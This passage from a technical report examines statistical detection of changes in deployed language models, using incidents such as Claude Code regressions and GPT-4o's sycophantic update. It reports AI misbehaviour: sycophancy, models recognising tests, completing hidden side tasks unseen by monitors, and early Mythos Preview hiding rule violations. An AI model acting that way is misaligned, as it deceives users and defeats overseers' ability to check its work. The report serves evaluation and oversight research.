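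In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes.

The rule also compares each day only with the day before, so it detects gradual rollouts poorly. A change that would push the statistic to 3.0 overnight raises it to only about 0.2 each day if the provider moves traffic to the new model evenly over two weeks. The researchers mention CUSUM charts as an alternative they have yet to explore. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would add up those small daily differences, but it would have to allow for the normal fluctuation in log probabilities on shared hardware.

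Limited access also restricts this kind of tracking. Only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. Benchmark-based tracking avoids both problems but costs more. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

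### Tracking from single output tokens

The same group's follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At a temperature of 0, rounding differences on the server determine which one is returned, so the first token varies between runs of the same prompt. After a tiny change to the model, the prompt gives the same first token every time.

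The tracker sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples up to five of these 50 times each as a reference. Each day after that, it samples each one three times and calculates the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies) between the new samples and the reference.

Suppose the reference is an even split between two tokens. Three new samples from an unchanged model give an average distance of 0.25, because three samples cannot split evenly. If the model now always picks one of the two tokens, the distance is 0.5. If it always picks a token that never appeared before, the distance is 1.

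The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for just as long. This is again a simple rule with no formal limit on false alarms. When an endpoint goes from returning two tokens to returning only one of them, the distance is right at the threshold, so the rule may have missed some changes. It also could not count any change in the first or last four days.

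Eight endpoints changed, and Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A program that kept using the old name would have received the new model's answers without any error. Two other alarms, on DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar swap, since Together had redirected that model to a successor on January 23.

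Eight changes in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the first study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that changes became more frequent. According to Chauvin in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, the group is continuing to monitor services and plans to publish live results.

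Other outside methods examine longer text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a formal sequential method. It sends ordinary-language prompts and accumulates e-values, the single bets from which an e-process is built, so the tester can stop at any time. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. These features could distinguish five OpenAI models from one another, but the researchers already knew that the models differed, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can detect small updates. An alarm from this method does at least identify which feature of the writing changed.

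### After the alarm, a safety test

A one-token alarm does not show which behaviour changed, if any, so it is a reason to repeat the safety test. For one model on Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

The team has to collect the earlier answers in advance, because the old model may no longer exist by the time of an alarm. The team needs 1,140 answers from every service at the start and another 1,140 after each alarm, using the sample size calculated earlier for a rise from 2% to 4%. For 189 services and 37 alarms, the total is about 258,000 answers. Testing every service weekly for the same 42.8 endpoint-years would take about 2.5 million. The team should also rescore the old answers with the current judge, in case the judge has drifted.

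If the new test finds no significant rise, the team can reset the baseline for log probabilities but should keep the original safety baseline, so that a series of small rises cannot go unnoticed.

A tracker that queries a model's API can miss changes to a product that uses the model. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving modified system prompts. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The prompts were part of the product on X, so a tracker querying xAI's API would probably have missed the changes.

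### A 2023 comparison and its one-sided test

Much of this work cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* Some scores rose and others fell sharply. In one well-known example, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says this happened without any version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that the versions were explicitly different, so the study did not detect a silent update. Part of the fall also occurred because the later version enclosed its code in formatting marks that the test treated as errors.

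One of the tasks was to say whether a number was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. On such a test, a model that can't recognize primes scores 100% if it always answers "yes" and 0% if it always answers "no". The answer GPT-4 usually gave had changed, and because the test contained only primes, this looked like a collapse in ability.

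A safety test that contains only harmful requests has the same flaw. Suppose an update cuts the unsafe-answer rate from 4% to 2% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 30%. The safety chart would show an improvement, although the model has mostly become more likely to refuse any request. Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and charting their refusal rate separately, would reveal the increase in unnecessary refusals.

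### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

Developers' own reports reveal more about causes than outside tracking does. None of the accounts below mentions a control chart, so judgements about whether one could have signalled a change earlier are inferences from the published facts.

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes:

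- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the tool appear frozen.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug while trying to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when such a session resumed. It cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model forgot why it was doing things.
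- On April 16, it added the instruction to keep answers short.

The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Their dates overlapped as follows.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | active | | |
| March 26 to April 6 | active | active | |
| April 7 to 9 | | active | |
| April 10 to 15 | | | |
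| April 16 to 19 | | | active |
| From April 20 | | | |

At least one of the three changes was in effect on 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 19. A chart with a moving baseline would soon have treated the degraded days as normal.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Staff often used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the lost-reasoning bug from engineers, who took over a week to find and confirm its cause. The API was unaffected, so an outside tracker that queried it would have missed all three changes.

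A chart would have added little for the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for speed, then reversed the decision after users said they preferred higher intelligence and slower responses.

The lost-reasoning bug might have been easier to detect, because it also prevented the tool from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A chart of the share of requests in resumed sessions that could not reuse stored input might have revealed the change within a day or two. It would have pointed engineers to a release on March 26, though it would not have shown that the model was forgetting its reasoning.

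A chart of the existing evaluations would have stayed flat for the short-answer instruction, since several weeks of testing had shown no regression. Only a broader set of tests revealed the 3% drop. Running that set before release would have been more useful than charting the narrower set for longer.

An outside tester with a modest budget would also have had trouble detecting these changes. If a tester runs 50 coding tasks a day with a success rate of about 50%, sampling gives each daily score a standard deviation of 7 points. A CUSUM tuned to a three-point drop, with one false alarm a year, would then take about 29 days to signal. If each change had lowered the score by three points, the tester would have had a reasonable chance of catching the first, which lasted 34 days, but the second lasted only 15 days and the third four. Repeating the same tasks could reduce the daily standard deviation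 to perhaps 5 points, but detection would still take about 18 days.

Complaints can also accumulate without one large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool and found several smaller issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features, but no single large problem. A method that searches complaints for one change point would still give a date, but the date might mean very little.

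### How pooling hides a shift

The three Claude Code changes were hard to detect partly because each affected a different part of the traffic. If a fraction w of sessions gets worse by some amount, the overall rate moves by only w times that amount.

Take an invented product in which users give a bad rating to 2% of sessions. A bug raises this to 6% in resumed sessions, which make up 5% of the total. The overall rate rises to

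0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.2%.

With 80% power, detecting the rise from 2% to 2.2% across all sessions takes about 81,000 rated sessions before the change and as many after it. Detecting the rise from 2% to 6% among resumed sessions takes about 370 resumed sessions before and after, or about 7,500 sessions of ordinary traffic in each period. Pooling all sessions therefore requires about 11 times as much traffic.

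A large product can collect 81,000 ratings, but ratings also vary from day to day because of things like outages, news stories and weekends. Suppose the product gets 10,000 ratings a day and these influences add a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A CUSUM on the overall rate, tuned to this rise and with one false alarm a year, then takes about 18 days to signal, which is longer than the 15 days the lost-reasoning bug lasted. A simple Shewhart chart on resumed sessions alone has about a 96% chance of signaling on the first day, even with the same daily noise.

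Choosing the slice is difficult because nobody working on the invented product knows beforehand that resumed sessions matter. The team could chart every combination of model, effort setting and session type, but 100 such charts with limits at three standard deviations would together produce about one false alarm a week from the upper limits alone.

A better approach is to use the developer's release records to tag the sessions each change can affect, then compare them with similar sessions that did not receive the change. If a random half of resumed sessions gets the new code, the same outages and news stories affect both groups, so most of the daily noise cancels out. In the invented product, this comparison would reach 370 sessions in each group after about a day and a half. The developer knows the date of the change, so the comparison doesn't require a change-point method.

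Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce a model's intelligence. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the public build.

### Bugs in a small share of requests

Dilution was even stronger in the summer of 2025, when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister of Anthropic, reports that from August 5 the company's routing system sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25 and 26, two more bugs appeared in the software that chooses output tokens. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of August 31. Engineers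 deployed the first fixes between September 2 and 4 and finished the rest by September 18.

An overall score could have revealed little in the first three weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes nearly a million answers before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points and about 2,600 answers on each side are enough, but misrouting stayed at that peak for only an hour.

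Those calculations assume that test prompts are routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but it decided only after the incident to run them continuously on its production systems. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A tester sending 1,000 prompts in one long session could have had nearly all of them misrouted or none, so the results would be far less informative than those from 1,000 independent prompts.

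The misrouting was also harder to detect through some providers. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so an auditor who queried Claude there would have found almost nothing wrong.

Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

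A chart of the existing evaluations would probably not have signalled before August 29. A chart of negative feedback might have signalled that day, because complaints rose sharply. But Anthropic already knew about the rise and did not immediately connect it to the load-balancing change. Marking every infrastructure change on the feedback chart would have helped more than a better statistical threshold.

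Another bug sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which simple statistics can detect. If one answer in 1,000 contained such characters, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a program can count them without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic had no such check at the time but later added one to its deployment process.

An exact software test catches some infrastructure faults better than any chart. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who was surprised that there seemed to be no unit tests (small automatic checks of single components). One of the bugs sometimes discarded the most probable next token. A test comparing the fast calculation with an exact one could detect this directly, if it covers the settings that trigger the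 fault. An evaluation of finished answers detects it only when the lost token leads to a visible mistake.

### A shift that users rewarded

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model much more sycophantic across ChatGPT's traffic, so dilution was not the main problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it acknowledges risks to mental health. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a change in a safety metric.

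No evaluation in OpenAI's release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Before release, offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good, and safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the internal hands-on testing, because some of them were more worried about the new tone and style.

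OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the positive user signals than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

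In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

User ratings therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. A control chart of those ratings would probably have shown either no alarm or an improvement. A two-sided chart might have flagged an unusually large rise, but only a team that investigated improvements would have acted on it.

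If the share of flattering or over-agreeable answers had risen from 10% to 20%, a direct measure of sycophancy would have needed only about 200 answers from each version to detect the rise with 80% power. These rates are hypothetical, since OpenAI published none. A chart across releases would have had a short baseline, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch a year earlier.

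OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. The second commitment covers failures that no metric measures yet. To make testers' impressions easier to weigh against A/B test results, OpenAI could show them unlabelled pairs of answers from the old and new models and ask which they trust less. If 20 testers each judged ten pairs and chose the new model's answer 120 times out of 200, a test that treats the judgements as independent would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. The real evidence would be somewhat weaker because judgements by the same tester resemble each other, but it would still be harder to dismiss than a remark that something felt off.

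## Trend breaks across released versions

With one point per release, a control chart takes years to signal a change, so developers tend to fit straight lines to the few points they have. In the most developed public case, Anthropic measured capability rather than safety behaviour, but used the result in a safety decision. Its scaling policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for such a speed-up by comparing the slopes of two lines.

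### The index and the slope ratio

The lines run through scores on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a method for placing people who sat different exams on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

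so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. Anthropic's fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position is uncertain. On a test with 500 independent questions, sampling error on this scale is 3.6 times as large at a score of 98% as at 50%.

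The slope ratio is the rate of improvement after a chosen break divided by the rate before it. Anthropic kept only models that set a new high and tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. This is a descriptive fit with no stated limit on false alarms.

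Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and repeated the analysis at each past release date using only data available then. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under the removals, but says the size of the bend varied significantly with the dataset and method.

### What nine points can show

Figures in Anthropic's next card, for Opus 4.7, allow a rough check. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. How surprising this gap is depends on how far models usually scatter around the line. Later refits of the index moved individual models by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so 1 to 2 points seems a reasonable range for the scatter.

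The table is a worked calculation that assumes a straight trend, independent normal scatter, eight releases spread evenly over 23 months, and a ninth release 61 days later.

| Scatter (standard deviation) | 95% prediction interval for the ninth model | Chance of a ratio of 1.86 or more, break at Opus 4.5 | Chance of 2 or more, break at Opus 4.6 | Chance of 4.3 or more, break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
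| 1 point | ± 3.0 points | 0.5% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 points | ± 4.5 points | 4% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | ± 6.0 points | 10% | 22% | 1% |

A ratio of 2 at the last break is weak evidence, because the later slope rests on two models released two months apart. A ratio of 4.3 would be rare. However, this calculation understates the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. The score's published interval, from 156.2 to 162.8, implies a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of benchmarks alone. If the other models scatter by 1.5 points, adding that error puts Mythos Preview about 2.3 standard deviations above the line instead of 3.1. It was probably above the old trend, but by an uncertain amount.

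Even if Mythos Preview really departed from the trend, the underlying pace may not have increased. If Mythos Preview was a one-time step of 5.8 points and the underlying slope never changed, the two-line method would give a slope ratio of about 2.1 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 with the break at Opus 4.6. If the slope had instead doubled at Opus 4.5 and stayed at that level, the ratio would be about 2 at both breaks. The published ratios rise steeply as the break moves toward the end, as they would with a single high last point.

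Counting only new highs adds to the problem. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line. It was not a new high, so it was left out of the fit. Including it would lower the ratio at the last break from 3.6 to 2.2, assuming Opus 4.6 lay exactly on the old line.

Trying several breaks also requires a stricter threshold. With nine points and one break fixed in advance, a change in slope is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 2.4 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction raises this threshold to 3.3 for the best of three breaks and 4.0 for the best of all seven positions between the first and last models. The corrected thresholds are somewhat too strict because neighbouring breaks use nearly the same data. Simulating straight-line trends with the observed scatter would give a more exact threshold.

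Anthropic's check at past release dates tests whether any new model might look like a break when it is the latest point. But it can't provide strong evidence with so few releases. If six releases have enough history to test and nothing has changed, the newest will still show the largest departure about one time in six.

### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, partly because staff who made the identifiable advances said in interviews that they had little help from the models of the time. The slope up to Mythos Preview also reflects work done with earlier models, so it is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can contribute. In addition, several contributions by the model that were initially reported as major turned out to be smaller on inspection.

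The remaining reason involves a survey in which technical staff estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, these figures imply that a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only about 30%.

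The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic judged the details too sensitive to publish. It shared more with outside reviewers. The survey calculation depends heavily on the assumed link between output and progress.

A larger model size may also explain a break in the trend. Mythos was a new class of model above Opus, and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos's position above the trend to its extra size. The result for Opus 4.7 supports this explanation. A trend line through whichever class leads will jump when a developer adds a bigger class, even if each class improves at its usual rate.

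### What later models did to the estimate

Anthropic reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either. The first real test of the bend was Mythos 5 in June, which Anthropic scored at 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview. A rise of 2.4 points in 63 days is equivalent to 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. If the steepest fitted slope had continued, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170.5, far above its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At the 1.86 ratio, it would have scored about 163.9, which is within the interval.

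Anthropic interpreted the result as an upward shift in the old trend line. Opus 5 then scored 162.1, the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Model size alone does not easily explain this, unless Opus 5 gained some of its ability from the larger models through training. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic went further for Mythos 5.1 and described the jump as "a one-time event". The scores in that model's card also show why an analyst shouldn't plot points from successive cards on one chart.

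| Model | Score in the model's own card | Score after the refit for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 159.46 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 161.98 |

Progress seems to stop after Opus 5 in the first column, but in the second, each model scores about 1.3 points higher than the one before. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks behind Mythos 5's score grew from 67 to 97 between the two cards. The shifts in score are well within the published error bars, but they are as large as the differences between models.

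An error in the scale can also move every point. The statistical note *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that the first chart used the wrong one of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet to anchor the index. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. A linear change of scale doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes, but it means that individual scores in the April chart can't be compared with later ones.

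The test also changed. The April chart showed two-piece fits at three breaks, while the charts for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show one line, fitted to the models before Mythos Preview. The later charts are used to check whether new models move further from that line. This is a better test of acceleration because the gap widens if the pace increases but stays constant after a one-time step.

Anthropic was less consistent in choosing which models counted as frontier. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio as a non-frontier model, noting that it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Anthropic then called Opus 5 "our previous frontier" in the Mythos 5.1 card. A rule set in advance, such as including every model within two points of the record score, would remove the need to decide case by case.

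Anthropic also qualified its description of the threshold. In April the company described it as compressing two years of progress into one. From Mythos 5 onward, it looked for a *sustained*, AI-attributable doubling. Requiring a sustained change protects against an alarm from a single high point, but it delays detection. If models are released every two months and their scores scatter by 2 points, detecting a doubling of the old slope with 80% power takes five models over eight months. Detecting a 50% increase takes seven models over a year.

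If the trend's slope doubled in April and stayed doubled, the newest model at the end of 2026 would be about 16 points above the old line, compared with about 6 points after a one-time step. Mythos 5 was 5.8 points above, assuming the June refit did not move the old line relative to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's margin as similar to that of other recent Mythos-class models. The data so far fit a one-time step much better than a lasting doubling, though a smaller acceleration is still possible.

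### Epoch AI and METR on the same jump

Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Based on this index, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* calls Mythos Preview a major advance in developing such attacks. This is consistent with the 5.8-point jump on Anthropic's general index, which equals about five months of progress at the old rate. The agreement makes it less likely that the jump came only from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

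The size of a break still depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this by recalculating models' scores from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. A developer that adds many coding tests just as its models improve at coding can unintentionally create a break.

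METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2024 this time horizon has doubled roughly every three months, compared with every six or seven months over the longer record. This is also a break in trend, and it came well before Mythos Preview.

In the statistical note, the logarithm of METR's time horizon follows Anthropic's index very closely, with an R² above 0.99 on the models that had both. That relationship predicts a horizon of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. But the longest task in METR's set at the time took 30 hours, and very few took more than 16. A jump of this size would exceed the range the metric could measure, so a flat stretch in METR's series would not have refuted the bend in Anthropic's index.

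METR also tested several of the models before release. On 38 of its hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR judged the result consistent with roughly on-trend progress. With Mythos 5.1, METR saw signs of above-trend improvement on one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model, but weaker results where the work required judgement. It also suspected that the Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain was too high.

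The dispute has continued. Anthropic released the next models in the line on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), four days after METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company. Mowshowitz strongly objects to Anthropic's treatment of the automated-research threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Behaviour across the same models

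Safety behaviour has no equivalent of the AECI, but Anthropic's automated audit comes closest. One AI model runs the target model through simulated situations, and another scores the target's behaviour. System cards compare each new model with some of its predecessors, which gives a rough ordering of the models.

| New model | Misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Best of all Claude models so far on essentially every measure |
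| Mythos 5 | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | Better than Sonnet 4.6, worse than recent Opus and Mythos models |
| Opus 5 | Better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

The sequence after Mythos Preview is down, down, up and slightly down, with no sign of a lasting shift. The direction of a change also depends on which classes of model are charted. Sonnet 5 appears as an improvement in a chart of only the Sonnet models but as a decline in a chart of every release. Charting each class separately avoids this problem but leaves even fewer points in each chart.

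An overall ranking can also hide large changes in particular behaviours. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that system card, lists the share of safe responses in long conversations about harmful subjects. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards.) The last column is a worked calculation of the number of independent conversations per version needed to detect each drop with 80% power.

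| Subject | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, through the API | 94% | 73% | 45 |
| Biological weapons, in the Claude.ai app | 92% | 89% | 1,500 |
| Tracking and surveillance | 96% | 73% | 35 |
| Influence operations | 79% | 65% | 160 |

Three of the four drops are large enough for quite small tests to detect, and they occurred in a release that did better than its predecessor in the overall audit. Results also depend on the surrounding product. In the two rows for biological weapons, the model became much less reliable through the API but changed little in the app, so a team that tested only the app would have missed the larger drop.

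By contrast, resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, improved overall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. However, when Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a sensitive subject, an older model takes over the request, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test hit one of these fallback models. Anthropic could therefore improve Fable's score considerably by choosing a more resistant fallback, without changing Fable itself. A useful chart would record which model answered each request.

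Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. So far the company has found only modest effects on behaviour. Suppose, though, that a model misbehaves in 4% of real cases and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate halves, from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the rate in real use stays at 4%. When measured misbehaviour falls as recognition rises, evaluators therefore need to check more realistic cases before treating the fall as progress.

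### Re-testing old models

All these comparisons depend on giving old and new models the same test. In the 5.1 audit, Mythos 5 was both the auditor and the judge. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after publishing the April audit of Mythos Preview, so the scores in that audit must come from a different set-up. Running the old models through the new audit gives comparable scores.

Small revisions to a test can reverse a ranking. Anthropic updated a test of practical virology knowledge so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for its risk assessment, which is probably right. But if a chart used the old version for one model and the new version for the other, the difference it showed would not match the difference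 measured on either version.

Sometimes a team needs two charts because the test serves two purposes. LinuxArena measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. A chart with a fixed monitor tracks the model's stealth, while one with the current monitor tracks how well the company's oversight is keeping up. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had meanwhile replaced its internal monitor, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Against Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview, after similar prompt tuning, had reached 15% in both settings against Opus 4.6. The change is therefore much smaller when each model is measured against the monitor in use at the time.

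The clearest published example of re-testing involves a test of research skill that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. While preparing the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the measured speed. In June 2026 it re-ran the test on ten models using one fixed configuration, with about 30 attempts per model.

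| Model | Published speed-up | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | +32% |
| Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× | +18% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× | +19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× | |
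| Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× | |

Mythos 5 was 14% better than Mythos Preview on equal hardware, but would have appeared 64% better without the re-run. The re-run also put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.6, reversing their published order. A check of the old figures found a misprint in Sonnet 4.6's card, which lists its speed-up as 16.53 instead of the 22.33 in Anthropic's original analysis.

One real change remained after the correction. Opus 4.8 scored 36% below Opus 4.7. In its transcripts, it usually stopped after a single round of further improvements, which seems to explain the lower score, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The equivalent for a safety metric would be a model that can still refuse a request but does so less consistently.

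Re-testing every old model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to re-run a few and apply the average correction to the rest, but this can introduce large errors. A developer that re-ran only Opus 4.5 would conclude that no correction was needed, while one that re-ran only Sonnet 4.6 would raise every old score by 59%. Across the eight models with both values, the average correction is 26%, and individual corrections typically differ from it by a factor of about 1.18. Re-running four models would determine the average to within about 9%, but the corrected score of any single old model could still be off by about 18%.

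When a test changes, a developer should re-run the models that matter most to the comparison, usually the last two or three, and use an average correction only for much older ones. It should do this while the old test still works, so that it can score the same models on both versions in the same week. Including an open-weight model each time also gives outsiders a fixed reference point.

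## Counts of incidents and other rare events

Re-running a test works for behaviour that shows up within a few thousand prompts, but some behaviour is far rarer. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that early versions of Mythos Preview had occasionally broken a rule and then hidden the violation. In one case the model got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate. In another it kept unauthorised file edits out of the change history. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code sessions, and none involving the final version.

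The worked figures below treat the early rate as exactly one in a million and assume independent events, unless they say otherwise.

### Counting uses between events

Suppose a team monitors 50,000 transcripts a day and expects 0.05 cover-ups a day, so 95% of days have none. The usual three-standard-deviation upper limit for a proportion is equivalent to 0.72 events, so every cover-up sets off the chart, about once every 20 days, even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never signal an improvement. Larger batches would help, but a batch large enough to average five events takes 100 days to fill.

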